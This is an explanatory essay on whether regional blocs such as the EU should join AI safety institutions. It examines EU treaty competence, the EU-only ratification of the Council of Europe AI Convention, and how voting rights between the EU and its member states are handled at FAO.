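# Should Regional Blocs Rather Than States Be Parties to AI Safety Institutions?

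## What does it mean for a bloc to join an international body?

Regional blocs are organisations through which neighbouring states act together, usually on trade and sometimes on many other matters. Examples include the European Union (EU), the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). Governments designed most international bodies for states, and most members are still states, but some bodies also admit blocs. The founders of a new body therefore have to decide whether a bloc may join and, if so, whether it replaces its member states or joins alongside them. The question now arises for artificial intelligence (AI) because governments have recently founded several bodies that deal with AI safety, and the EU, which has had a detailed AI law since 2024, already takes part in some of them.

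These bodies differ in what they can do. A treaty binds whoever ratifies it. The first one on AI is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (the AI Convention), which was opened for signature in September 2024 by the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. Standard-setting bodies write technical rules that governments and companies can adopt. Much of this work on AI happens in the International Organization for Standardization, whose members are national standards institutes. Testing networks compare methods for measuring what AI models can do. In July 2026 one of them, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, finished its first guidance for outside evaluators. It covers choosing benchmarks, keeping results comparable and drawing out a model's full abilities, according to *International evaluation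 best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). An international agency with the right to inspect AI developers has been proposed, but none exists.

Joining a body that publishes advice commits a member to very little, but joining an agency that could send inspectors would bring duties that someone would need the legal power to perform.

### States only, the bloc alone, or both

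Some international bodies admit only states, including the World Health Organization (WHO) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. A bloc without a seat can still have influence if its member states agree on a position beforehand and each argue and vote for it, as EU states regularly do. In 1993 the EU's Court of Justice considered a labour convention that only states could join. It held that when the EU has authority over a subject but cannot join the treaty, its member states can act jointly on its behalf.

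The bloc can also join alone. The EU has long held one seat for all its members in the Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization, which sets catch limits. Denmark and France have seats too, but only for Greenland, the Faroe Islands and Saint-Pierre and Miquelon, which the EU's fisheries policy does not cover. Lawyers call a treaty that the EU joins without its member states an EU-only agreement. The EU chose this form for the AI Convention, which it ratified on 15 May 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

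A bloc can also join alongside its members, which makes the treaty a mixed agreement. The EU and all 27 of its states belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO) and to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). Mixed agreements are slow because each member state has to ratify them. The EU and Canada signed a mixed trade agreement in 2016, and several member states had still not ratified it at the start of 2025. Much of that agreement has applied provisionally since 2017, which reduced the harm from the delay. A mixed treaty on AI could face the same wait, and the models that were current when it was signed would be several generations old by the time the last parliament voted.

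A member of an international body can vote, propose texts and hold up a consensus, and it takes on the obligations of membership. An observer attends, receives the documents and may usually speak, often after the members have finished. The EU is an observer in the UN General Assembly, and since 2011 it has had more rights than most observers. Its representatives can speak early in debates and present proposals that its member states have agreed on, but they cannot vote or put forward candidates for office. An observer's right to speak can also be disputed. At a 2001 meeting of a committee of the Codex Alimentarius Commission, the joint FAO and WHO body that sets international food standards, Bolivia's delegation questioned whether a consumer group with observer status could take part in a debate about membership. The secretariat answered that it could, according to FAO's *Membership in the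 Codex Alimentarius Commission of Regional Economic Integration Organizations*.

### Competence

Which of these arrangements the EU can use depends on competence, the legal power to act on a subject. The EU's founding treaties divide competence between the EU and its member states.

Exclusive competence is a power that only the EU may use, such as the power to set customs tariffs. France cannot set its own tariff on imported steel, and it cannot sign a tariff agreement with Japan unless the EU authorises it to.

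Under shared competence, member states may act only where the EU has not. For example, each state could write its own AI rules until the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. Since then, states can legislate only on what the act leaves open, as Italy did in 2025 when it made spreading harmful deepfakes a crime.

The EU can gain exclusive power to make treaties on a subject where it shares lawmaking power with its member states. The Court of Justice established this principle in 1971, in a case about an international agreement on the working hours of road transport crews. It held that once the EU has adopted common rules on a subject, member states may no longer make international commitments that affect those rules. The EU's treaties now contain the same principle. So by adopting the AI Act, which is on its face a law about products sold in Europe, the EU also gained power over any AI treaty that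 overlaps with it.

This power has limits, though, and AI safety work comes close to them. National security remains the responsibility of each member state, and the AI Act does not apply to AI systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes. A treaty on how companies document their models would fall well inside EU competence. A treaty under which governments exchange classified findings on whether a model helps people build biological weapons might not, and EU lawyers would probably dispute the question. An agreement covering both subjects would therefore probably take the mixed form.

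### Why the EU can bind its members

The EU's competence matters because its member states cannot ignore what the EU does with it, which makes the EU unusual. They agreed by treaty that EU regulations apply directly in national law and override conflicting national rules. On most subjects, including those the AI Act covers, national ministers vote by qualified majority, which takes 55% of the states with 65% of the population, so a government that loses the vote still has to comply. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can take a state that does not comply to the Court of Justice, which can fine it. International agreements that the EU concludes also bind its institutions and all its member states, including those that did not sign individually.

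Whether a bloc can bind its members matters to the other parties. A country that makes a deal with the EU on AI testing gets a partner that can turn the deal into law in 27 countries. Most other blocs have no such power. ASEAN's governments decide by consensus, and their 2024 guide to AI governance is voluntary. If ASEAN promised that developers in the region would submit to testing, each member government would still have to pass its own law, and ASEAN could do nothing to one that refused.

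Treaty drafters call blocs of the stronger kind regional economic integration organisations, meaning organisations to which states have transferred powers over certain subjects, including the power to make decisions that bind those states. Member governments wrote the term into FAO's constitution in 1991 so that the European Community, the EU's predecessor, could join. The wording is deliberately general, and other blocs could qualify.

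### Who sits in today's AI bodies

Governments have not followed a single pattern for AI so far. The table shows the position in five bodies as of late 2026, except for the World AI Cooperation Organization, whose figures are from August.

| Body | Who takes part | The EU | EU member states |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US | Member | France only |
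| G7 | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US, with the EU | Attends every summit but never holds the presidency | France, Germany and Italy |
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity | No seat | No seats; at most two experts of any one nationality |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Governments and other interested parties | Takes part and makes statements | Take part and can make their own statements |
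| World AI Cooperation Organization | 37 states; any state can join | No seat; could at most be an observer | None |

The International Network is the nearest thing to an AI safety institution with a bloc as a full member. Governments set it up in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, it took its present name at a meeting in San Diego a year later, when the UK also became its coordinator. The AI Office, a Commission department that supervises general-purpose AI models such as those behind chatbots, represents the EU. France is also a member through its own institute, which published a paper in July 2026 on what evaluators should prioritise when time and money are short, alongside papers from the Singaporean and Canadian institutes. France is therefore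 represented both directly and through the EU, while Germany, Spain and the other 24 EU countries are represented only through the EU. This overlap has little effect on the other members because the Network issues non-binding guidance, but it would matter more if the Network's ten members began to take binding decisions.

The two UN bodies avoid the membership question in different ways. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel whose members do not represent anyone (*Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, 2025). The Secretary-General recommends 40 people from an open call and the General Assembly appoints them for three years, with no more than two from the same country or the same employer. The country limit applies to Finns and Germans separately, not to EU nationals as a group. The panel presented its first report in Geneva in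 July 2026 after three months' work, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026).

The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue as a yearly meeting, and nearly 170 states attended the first one. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars of the statements made there, shows how loose the speaking rules are. The EU made a statement, and so did Finland, one of its members. The Group of 77 and China, an alliance of developing countries, made a joint statement although it is a negotiating group with no power to sign a treaty. The EU, like Australia and Uruguay, asked for AI grounded in human rights law, while the Group of 77 statement did not mention human rights.

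Nobody had to count these statements, because the Dialogue does not vote and its main product is a summary by the two chairs. That may change a little at the next session, in New York in May 2027, since the General Assembly has asked the chairs to hold consultations between governments and agree "common understandings" on priorities. The Assembly also restricted both UN bodies to non-military AI, which keeps them mostly within areas where the EU has power to speak.

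China's World AI Cooperation Organization has gone furthest towards a membership of states alone. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). The organization operates outside the UN system (Caixin Global, *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations*, 2026). Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed on 31 July (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026), and by August there were 37 members.

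WAICO's terms of entry appear in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), a summary from a European project that follows standardisation in China. Any state can join. An intergovernmental organisation can become an observer if the member states approve it through WAICO's council. Seven of ASEAN's eleven countries are on SESEC's list of members, including Indonesia, Malaysia and Vietnam, but ASEAN itself could only be an observer. No EU state is on the list. One that wanted to join would have to do so without the EU as a fellow member, and would need the EU's permission to make commitments on any subject the AI Act covers.

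Proposals for a stronger international AI agency have also mostly focused on states. In 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then leaders of OpenAI, called for something like the IAEA for the most powerful systems, and the IAEA's statute opens membership only to states. The same year, *International Governance of Civilian AI*, by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposed an organisation that would certify state jurisdictions, rather than companies, against common safety standards. States would then refuse imports that depend on AI from uncertified jurisdictions.

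The EU fits that second design awkwardly. The Commission supervises the makers of general-purpose models for all 27 countries, while national authorities supervise most other AI systems. To certify France, the organisation would have to inspect the Commission as well as the French authorities, and if it found fault with the Commission, it would presumably have to withhold certificates from all 27 states. Letting the EU apply for its own certificate would solve part of this, but the EU would then need some standing in the organisation.

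### The four problems

The 2001 Codex meeting shows what other countries can object to when a bloc asks to join. The European Community was a member of FAO but not of WHO, and it wanted rules that would let it take part in Codex as a member. Sweden presented its case. The United States replied that a bloc's membership should not infringe the principle of "one nation, one vote", citing a 1991 opinion by the UN's chief lawyer, and added that Codex would suffer if it lost the variety of its members' views. Canada, Australia, Malaysia and Singapore took similar positions. Argentina liked the idea because other regions might use it one day, but asked for a legal report on whether the Community had competence over food standards. Sweden answered that debates would hardly change and that the Community would gain no extra votes. The committee reached no decision and sent both sets of proposed rules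 to the Commission.

An AI body that admits a bloc will face the same objections, and one more that nobody raised that day. Before a discussion starts, the other delegations need to know who speaks for the bloc. The Commission would presumably speak for the EU on general-purpose models, but some national ministers would want to speak for themselves on police use of AI. The body also has to decide whether the bloc gets one vote, 27, or none while its member states vote separately. It has to know who answers for a breach. If the EU promises that inspectors may enter a data centre and a national authority turns them away, the injured party needs to know whether to complain to Brussels or to the national capital, and each may blame the other. Membership can also help or hinder the setting of standards. The EU can turn an agreed standard into law in 27 countries at once, but its negotiators may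 have no authority to change a position that 27 governments took months to settle.

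## How does the first AI treaty treat the EU?

The AI Convention is the first treaty on AI, and the EU joined it without any of its member states. Almost two years passed between the European Commission's first proposal and the EU's ratification, while the 27 governments argued about whether to join too and what they should get in return for staying out.

A Council of Europe committee drafted the text between June 2022 and March 2024. All 46 member states took part, as did eleven states from outside the organisation, among them the US, Canada, Japan and Australia. The Commission negotiated for the EU on a mandate from the Council of the EU, usually just called the Council, where ministers from the 27 governments meet to adopt laws and authorise treaties. (It has nothing to do with the Council of Europe, despite the name.)

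The treaty's duties, set out in full in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), are broad and fairly light. Each party must ensure that public authorities use AI consistently with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must have ways to assess risks, hear complaints and oversee compliance. For private companies, a party can either apply the same principles or choose "other appropriate measures". The treaty excludes national defence and most research on unreleased systems. It has no inspectors and no court. Within two years of joining, and periodically afterwards, parties report on what they have done. They settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. They also meet in a Conference of the Parties, which can recommend how to interpret the text and consider amendments. A seat in that Conference is the main thing a party gains, so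 the EU's governments fought over it.

### The dispute over who could sign

The Council of Europe had scheduled the treaty's signing for 5 September 2024 in Vilnius. On 26 June, the European Commission asked the Council of the EU to let the EU sign without its member states. The Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) relies on the principle, now in the EU's treaties, that only the EU may conclude agreements that could affect its common rules. The Court of Justice has held that an agreement can affect those rules when EU law already covers the agreement's subject to a large extent.

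The Commission compared the Convention with the AI Act, which the EU had adopted thirteen days earlier, and found that the two matched. Both apply to public authorities and companies, and both leave out national security, defence and research. The AI Act sets out in detail much of what the Convention states in general terms, such as risk assessment, record-keeping and the labelling of AI-generated content. The Commission concluded that the EU's power was exclusive and that only the EU should join.

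The Court does not require a conflict for a treaty to "affect" EU rules, so the Convention can affect them even though the Commission described it as fully compatible with EU law. Suppose Spain had promised Japan by treaty that a human would review a certain kind of automated decision. If the EU later dropped that requirement from its own law and barred member states from keeping it, Spain would have to break one commitment or the other. The exclusive power exists partly to stop member states from limiting the EU's freedom to change its laws in this way.

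Bertuzzi (2024), in *EU’s signature of world’s first AI treaty faces delay amid deadlock*, reported on 8 July that many EU governments were clashing with the Commission over who had the competence to sign. Most of them did not think the EU would be ready to sign by early September.

They reached a compromise in August. The Council of the EU's *Council Decision on the signing, on behalf of the European Union* (2024) kept the Commission's main point, that only the EU would join, and added four paragraphs. One limits what the Commission may say about national security, another deals with votes in the Conference, a third gives each member state a place in the EU's delegation, and the fourth leaves the question of competence open for later treaties.

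Governments voted in writing. When the vote closed on the evening of 28 August, 24 had voted in favour and three had abstained, according to the Council of the EU's *End of Written Procedure* (2024), which does not name the three. When the Council decides by qualified majority, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against, but three were far too few to block the decision. Eight days later Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the Commission, represented the EU at the ceremony in Vilnius, according to a notice from the EU's diplomatic service, *The European Commission signs historic Council of Europe Framework Convention* (EEAS, 2024).

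The Commission, Portugal and France each attached a statement to the vote. Together, the statements make it fairly clear that the governments had agreed on a text but not on the law behind it.

### Was the EU's power really exclusive?

Portugal argued that the EU and its member states share competence over the Convention, particularly on subjects that the AI Act leaves out. Member states have never given the EU power over national security, and the Commission's case for exclusive EU competence depended on the Convention leaving that subject out, as the AI Act does. Portugal pointed out that this exclusion is partial. Under Article 3(2), a party need not apply the Convention to AI activities that protect its national security, but only "with the understanding that" those activities respect international law, including human rights law, and the party's own democratic institutions.

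The Convention's wording gives Portugal some support. Under Article 3(4), defence matters "do not fall within the scope" of the Convention, and the drafters could have used the same words for national security if they had wanted to exclude it as completely. In its decision, the Council nevertheless describes national security activities as excluded from the Convention's scope, which simplifies Article 3(2).

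Even so, Portugal's point probably does not make the competence shared. The international law that Article 3(2) refers to already binds each member state, so the Convention adds little to it. The Court's test also requires EU law to cover the subject only to a large extent, so a small gap is allowed. But the Court has not ruled on this treaty, and a government would have some basis for arguing the opposite.

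Italy argued the opposite a year later. In July 2025 all 27 governments voted to ask the European Parliament for its consent to ratification, but Italy added a statement, which the Council of the EU's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) reproduces. Italy saw reasons for "concurrent competence", meaning that member states kept some power to join. It cited national security, as Portugal had, and said that the AI Act needs national legislation before it works fully. The second argument looks weaker, because many EU laws need national legislation to name an authority or set fines, and that does not normally give member states back the power to make treaties on the subject.

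The governments limited what the Commission could do, but they also improved its legal argument. The Commission had written that the Convention "coincides with" the AI Act and other EU law. This was open to attack because the AI Act mainly regulates products, while the Convention also covers discrimination, privacy and elections. The Council changed the claim to "coincide to a large extent" and listed the EU laws that fill the gaps, including those on equal treatment, data protection, online platforms and political advertising. The Commission used the Council's version when it proposed ratification in 2025. If someone challenges the EU's exclusive power over the Convention, that list will be an important part of the defence.

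### The 27 votes

In its statement, France wanted to be sure that EU members would not lose influence in the Conference by joining through the EU. It did not contest the EU's competence.

The Convention leaves voting rules to its Conference, which consists of the parties' representatives. Under Article 23, the Conference must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus within twelve months of the Convention taking effect. If each party had one vote, the EU would have the same weight as Andorra, whereas its 27 member states would have 27 votes if they joined separately. The Council's compromise was that the EU would join alone and try to get all 27 votes. In a Conference of five parties, that would be far more than all the other parties' votes combined.

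The second step of the compromise is that, if the EU fails to get 27 votes, the Commission should propose that member states join alongside it. The EU can authorise this even where its competence is exclusive. In 2019 it authorised its member states to ratify an update to the Council of Europe's data protection convention, because the EU could not ratify the update itself. Article 30 of the AI Convention opens it to all members of the Council of Europe, so only EU law keeps France and Germany out.

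The Commission was less willing to commit to the second step than to the first. In its 2024 statement it promised to "strive" for 27 votes, and said that if it failed it would consider "other appropriate courses of action". It added that the decision must not interfere with its right to decide what to propose. France responded with its own statement insisting on the "two-steps approach". If the EU got neither the votes nor the right for member states to join, France would consider that nobody was properly defending the EU's interests, and would examine "all appropriate steps", which it did not specify.

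The European Commission later moved towards France's position. In the explanatory part of its *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), it wrote that it "will propose" letting the member states join if the 27 votes fail. But Italy repeated the demand that summer, so the governments were evidently not relying on the promise.

The governments had some reason to be careful. The Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), which approved ratification, repeats the compromise almost word for word, but only in its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law. Its four articles do little more than approve the Convention and the EU's declarations, and provide that the EU will carry it out through the AI Act and other EU laws. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but recitals alone do not create obligations, and this one says only that the Commission "should" propose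 authorising member states to join. The Council cannot authorise them until the Commission does so. If the Commission refused, it would face a serious political row, and perhaps a lawsuit over its duty to cooperate with the governments, but they could not simply outvote it.

### What the member states kept

The Commission represents the EU in the Conference and casts its votes, but the decision gives governments several ways to influence what the EU does there. The Council must formally adopt the EU's position before the Conference adopts anything with legal effects, such as its rules of procedure. The Council should also help to prepare every other position, "whatever its nature". In its statement, France also asked for full and regular reports from the Commission and enough time for governments to negotiate.

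Each member state can send one representative to meetings as part of the EU delegation, so a full delegation would include 27 national officials as well as Commission staff. Smaller parties may find this a little overwhelming, but it is also useful to them. If Norway proposes a change to a recommendation, the Commission can find out informally at the meeting whether the 27 governments would accept it.

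The EU's member states also have a role through the Council of Europe itself. The Conference can propose amendments to the Convention, but the organisation's Committee of Ministers has to approve them, and all 46 Council of Europe members have a seat there while the EU does not. So France can vote on amending a treaty it has not joined, while the EU, which has joined it, cannot vote at that stage. The EU can still block an approved amendment, because it takes effect only after every party accepts it. The 27 EU states also help fund the Conference through the Council of Europe's ordinary budget, and the EU has to contribute separately because it is not a member.

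Under the last safeguard, the EU and its member states will assess competence afresh for any future AI agreement, and for any amendment to this one, according to what it contains. Governments therefore did not concede a general principle in 2024. But the safeguard probably changes less than it seems to, because whether a power is exclusive depends on how far EU law covers the subject, and the Council cannot alter that test in a recital. As the EU adopts more law on AI, it will have exclusive power to conclude more AI treaties.

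### Nobody speaks on national security

The Commission must not discuss or take a position on AI activities that protect national security when it attends the Conference. The member states are responsible for national security, and they did not want the Commission to gain authority over it by discussing it.

The result is awkward for the other parties. Suppose Switzerland asked how an EU country's intelligence service used AI to select people for surveillance, and whether the service respected human rights law, as Article 3(2) assumes. The Commission could not answer. An official from that country might be in the room, but only as a member of the EU delegation, and the country is not a party. Switzerland would have to raise the matter elsewhere, perhaps bilaterally or through the Council of Europe's human rights bodies.

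The limit on the Commission may also be broader than the exclusion in EU law. The AI Act excludes systems used *exclusively* for national security, but the Commission has to stay silent on the looser category of activities *related to* the protection of national security. If a border police force and an intelligence service used the same face recognition system, the AI Act would apply to the police force's use of it. It is less certain that the Commission could discuss that system freely in the Conference, and a cautious official might say nothing.

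This may be tolerable in a treaty mainly about human rights. It would be a bigger problem in a body dealing with dangerous capabilities, because much of the useful information about AI and weapons comes from security agencies. The EU could describe what companies had told its AI Office, but not what those agencies knew.

The EU also did not tell the other parties where its powers end. Some treaties require a bloc to submit a declaration of competence, stating which subjects belong to the bloc and which to its member states, but the AI Convention does not. When the EU ratified the Convention, it attached two declarations. In one, it undertook to apply the Convention's principles to private companies through the AI Act. In the other, it specified the territory that the Convention covers "with regard to the competence of the Union", without explaining how far that competence goes.

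### EU rules between EU members

Under Article 27(2) of the Convention, parties that belong to the EU apply EU rules to each other on the subjects the Convention covers. Lawyers call this a disconnection clause.

Suppose Portugal and Germany were both parties, and a Portuguese ministry screened benefit claims with a system from a German company. If the two governments disagreed about the system, they would apply the AI Act. If the company were Swiss, and Switzerland had also joined, the whole Convention would apply between Portugal and Switzerland. Countries outside the EU have often disliked this kind of clause because it lets EU states follow different rules from other parties to the same treaty. To limit the effect, the drafters required EU states to respect the Convention's object and purpose when applying EU rules to each other, and to meet their full obligations to other parties.

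The clause currently applies to nobody because no EU member state is a party. That could change if the EU fails to get its 27 votes and the member states join, or if the EU admits a state that is already a party. Seven signatories of the Convention are candidates for EU membership, including Montenegro and Albania. If Montenegro ratified the Convention and then joined the EU, the EU would have to decide whether Montenegro could stay in a treaty that the other members may not join.

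Article 27(2) also covers non-EU parties to the extent that EU rules bind them. This could matter to Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, which follow much of the EU's single market law through the European Economic Area.

### Why the treaty is not yet in force

The EU took twenty months from signature to ratify the treaty, although no national parliament had to vote on it. The Commission proposed ratification in June 2025. The European Parliament consented in March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The Council adopted its decision on 21 April, and the EU ratified on 15 May at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău, Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026).

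The Convention has not yet taken effect. Under Article 30, five signatories must ratify it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. It takes effect on the first day of the month following a three-month wait after the last required ratification. If that ratification arrived on 20 December 2026, for example, the Convention would take effect on 1 April 2027.

The EU is a signatory but not a member of the Council of Europe, so it counts towards the five but not the three. All 27 EU member states belong to the Council of Europe, but they may not ratify without the EU's permission. That leaves 19 other Council of Europe members, shown in the table beside the other groups. The signature figures come from the Dutch Treaty Database as of 23 October 2026.

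| Group | States or bodies | Signed | Ratified | Counts towards the five | Counts towards the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The EU | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes | No |
| EU member states | 27 | 0 | 0 | Only if the EU authorises them | Only if the EU authorises them |
| Other Council of Europe states | 19 | 15 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Other states that helped to draft the Convention | 11 | 5 | 0 | Yes | No |

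By late October, the EU was the only one of the Convention's 21 signatories to have ratified it, and news outlets had reported no other ratification by early December. The Convention needs four more ratifications to enter into force, and three of them must come from the 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU. The fourth could come from the same group or from Canada, Israel, Japan, the US or Uruguay, which have also signed. Of the 19, only Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye had not signed.

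If the EU had chosen a mixed agreement, any four of its member states could have supplied the remaining ratifications. The 19 were free to ratify all along and none has, so the EU's choice is not the only cause of the delay. But that choice excluded more than half of the states that could have counted towards the required three, including most of the large ones.

At least two of the obvious candidates to ratify, Switzerland and the UK, are moving slowly. The Swiss government decided in February 2025 to ratify, but it wants to change Swiss law first. It plans to open a consultation on the draft law in spring 2027, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by OFCOM, the Swiss federal communications office. Parliament would debate the law after that, so ratification before 2028 looks unlikely. In June 2026, a member of the House of Lords asked when the UK government would ratify. The minister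 gave no date and replied that the Convention was flexible and created no new human rights obligations, according to the debate reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Smaller states may ratify sooner. Andorra, Iceland, Moldova and San Marino, together with the EU, could bring the Convention into force. The five would then have to agree by consensus on how many votes the EU should have.

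The EU could bring the Convention into force sooner by authorising a few of its member states to ratify now. Under the compromise, however, the Commission should propose this only if the EU has failed to get its 27 votes, and the Conference cannot settle the votes until the Convention is in force. Authorising member states earlier would require a new proposal from the Commission, which has argued since 2024 that the EU should join without them.

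## Who decides when the bloc speaks for its members?

Because the EU joined the AI Convention without its member states, the other parties will deal only with the Commission. In a body where the EU and its member states all have seats, the other members need to know whether the EU or the 27 governments will speak and vote on each subject. FAO, the UN's food agency, has dealt with this problem since November 1991, when the European Community became a member alongside its then twelve member states. The EU took over the Community's seat in 2009.

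FAO's work ranges from grain prices to famine relief, and the EU's powers differ from one subject to the next. Only the EU can set a tariff on imported wheat, for example, but Sweden can run its own food aid programme whatever the EU does.

### From a general declaration to a list for each meeting

Under Article II of FAO's constitution, a bloc that applies to join must submit a declaration of competence, and FAO presumes that the member states have kept every power not listed in it. In 1991 the European Community claimed exclusive competence over trade policy and the conservation of fish stocks, and weaker powers over subjects such as agriculture, the environment, research and development aid. It filed a new declaration in 1994. Paragraph 7 of Article II requires the EU to notify FAO when the division of powers changes.

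Such a declaration isn't enough to run a meeting, because a debate about soya grown on cleared forest land might count as trade, agriculture, environment or aid. Rule XLII of FAO's General Rules therefore requires the EU or its member states to indicate, before any meeting, which side has competence on "any specific question" and which will vote on "each particular agenda item". Any other member can ask which side is competent on a question, and the EU or its member states must answer. If an item involves both EU and national powers, both sides may join the debate, but only one may vote, and the meeting considers only that side's remarks when making its decision.

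An arrangement that the Council and the Commission made in December 1991, and amended in 1992 and 1995, governs how EU officials fill in the list. They go through the agenda in a Council working party of national officials, which the Commission also attends. If the two sides cannot agree, the question goes to Coreper, the committee of the member states' ambassadors to the EU. For the meeting of FAO's governing council on 8–12 June 2026, officials had a first draft on 19 May, a working party meeting on 22 May and a revised draft on 25 May, according to the Council of the European Union's *181st session of the FAO Council* (2026), an entry in the Austrian parliament's register of EU documents.

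The list also determines who drafts the position on each item and who delivers it, according to the Council of the European Union's *The role of the European Union in the Food and Agriculture Organisation* (2015). The Commission or the EU's delegation in Rome speaks on EU subjects, and the member states speak on theirs. On shared subjects, the speaker may come from the Commission's side or from the country that holds the Council's six-month presidency. An official who wins an argument over how an item is labelled therefore often gets to speak on it too.

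### One agenda, 42 entries

The EU side's list of who was competent on what at the 2025 session of the FAO Conference, the organization's highest body, has 42 entries (*Заявление о компетенции и праве голоса*, 2025, in Russian). The member states alone were competent on 11 of them, including elections, applications for membership and the scale of contributions. The EU alone was competent on one, its own payment towards FAO's costs. The other 30 were shared.

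Voting rights were divided more unevenly, with the member states voting on 39 entries and the EU on three: its own payment and the reports of the committees on commodities and fisheries. The member states had the vote on 28 of the 30 shared entries, including FAO's budget, proposals for international days of milk and coffee, and the report of the Committee on Agriculture, even though the EU has legislated heavily on farming. The list for the previous Conference, in FAO's *Statement of Competence and Voting Rights Submitted by the European Union* (2023), follows almost the same pattern.

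The division of votes between the EU and its member states varies with the subject. FAO's Committee on Commodity Problems mostly discusses markets and trade, and FAO's *Declaration of Competences and Voting Rights Submitted by the European Union* (2024) gives the EU the vote on eight of the committee's 17 entries, five of them as matters of EU competence alone. The governing body of FAO's treaty on plant genetic resources met in Lima in November 2025, and the member states had the vote on all 26 entries, including a proposal to amend the treaty, according to FAO's *Statement of Competence and Voting Rights submitted by the European Union* (2025). They also had the vote on all seven entries, mostly elections, in FAO's list for a one-day session of the FAO Council in July 2025.

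| Meeting | Entries | EU competence | Shared | Member state competence | EU votes | Member states vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference, July 2023 | 42 | 1 | 29 | 12 | 3 | 39 |
| Committee on Commodity Problems, September 2024 | 17 | 5 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 9 |
| Conference, June–July 2025 | 42 | 1 | 30 | 11 | 3 | 39 |
| Council, July 2025 | 7 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| Plant genetic resources treaty, November 2025 | 26 | 0 | 21 | 5 | 0 | 26 |

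FAO usually decides by consensus, so the voting columns mainly show who negotiates. Other countries deal with the Commission on trade and fish, and with the national governments on nearly everything else. The label "shared" does not help them much, since it covers 90 of the table's 134 entries and the member states had the vote on 83 of those.

### The fishing vessels case

The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 1996 that the governments cannot simply give themselves the vote on every shared item. The case began in 1993, when FAO's members were finishing an agreement to stop fishing vessels from escaping conservation rules on the high seas by switching their registration to a lax country. The Commission accepted that the subject was shared, because registering ships is a national power. It still wanted to cast the vote, because the agreement was mainly about conserving fish stocks. On 16 March,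 Coreper gave the vote to the member states, according to the Court. The Council let that stand in November, and the Commission asked the Court to annul the Council's decision.

Under the 1991 arrangement, the Community was to vote on a shared item if the thrust of the issue lay in an area of exclusive Community competence. In the *Judgment of the Court* (1996), the European Court of Justice held that the agreement fell "essentially" within fisheries conservation, so the Council had broken the arrangement. According to European Sources Online, Advocate General Francis Jacobs had advised the Court to dismiss the case as inadmissible, but the judges accepted it and annulled the Council's decision.

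The Court enforced that arrangement even though the Council and the Commission had made it voluntarily. Geerardyn (2024), in *The status of the European Union as a party to international agreements*, a master's thesis from Vienna, takes this as a sign that EU institutions and member states are legally, not just politically, bound to cooperate abroad. The thrust test also explains why the EU had the vote on two entries in the 2025 Conference list even though competence was shared.

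The Commission won its case more than two years after FAO adopted the agreement in November 1993, and the judgment did not undo the adoption. In a dispute like this one, the side that prevails before the meeting gets to vote, even if a court later rules against it.

### How EU rules limit states in other bodies

The thrust test depends on which subjects belong exclusively to the EU. The Court has expanded that group over time by widening the ERTA (European Road Transport Agreement) doctrine, the 1971 principle that member states may not make treaties affecting EU rules.

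*Restricting Member State Participation in International Organisations in Favour of the Union* (Rooney, 2022) traces the growth of the EU's exclusive power to conclude treaties. The risk that a treaty will affect EU rules is enough to give the EU this power. The EU Court of Justice compares the treaty's rules with the EU's as whole systems, not clause by clause, and considers rules the EU can be expected to adopt as well as those it already has.

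In 2009 the Court extended the doctrine from signing treaties to making proposals in international organisations. Greece had submitted a proposal on ship security to the International Maritime Organization (IMO), which admits only states. The IMO had adopted no new rule as a result, but the Court held that Greece had broken EU law by starting a procedure that could lead to a new rule and was likely to affect EU rules.

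The same ruling would apply to EU states in a states-only AI agency. Suppose Denmark joined one and proposed that developers test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. The AI Act already uses a computing threshold to identify the models with the strictest duties, so Denmark would probably be breaking EU law even if the agency rejected the proposal. If the agency excluded the EU, the 27 member states would still have to agree on a common position in Brussels on subjects that the AI Act covers, and then present it as their own.

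Rooney also describes two limits on the doctrine. It does not apply where the EU has no rules, or where EU rules set only a minimum that member states may exceed. The second limit gives governments little freedom under the AI Act, which mostly does not let them impose stricter requirements on the same systems. The first matters more, because the act does not cover military uses, national security or much research.

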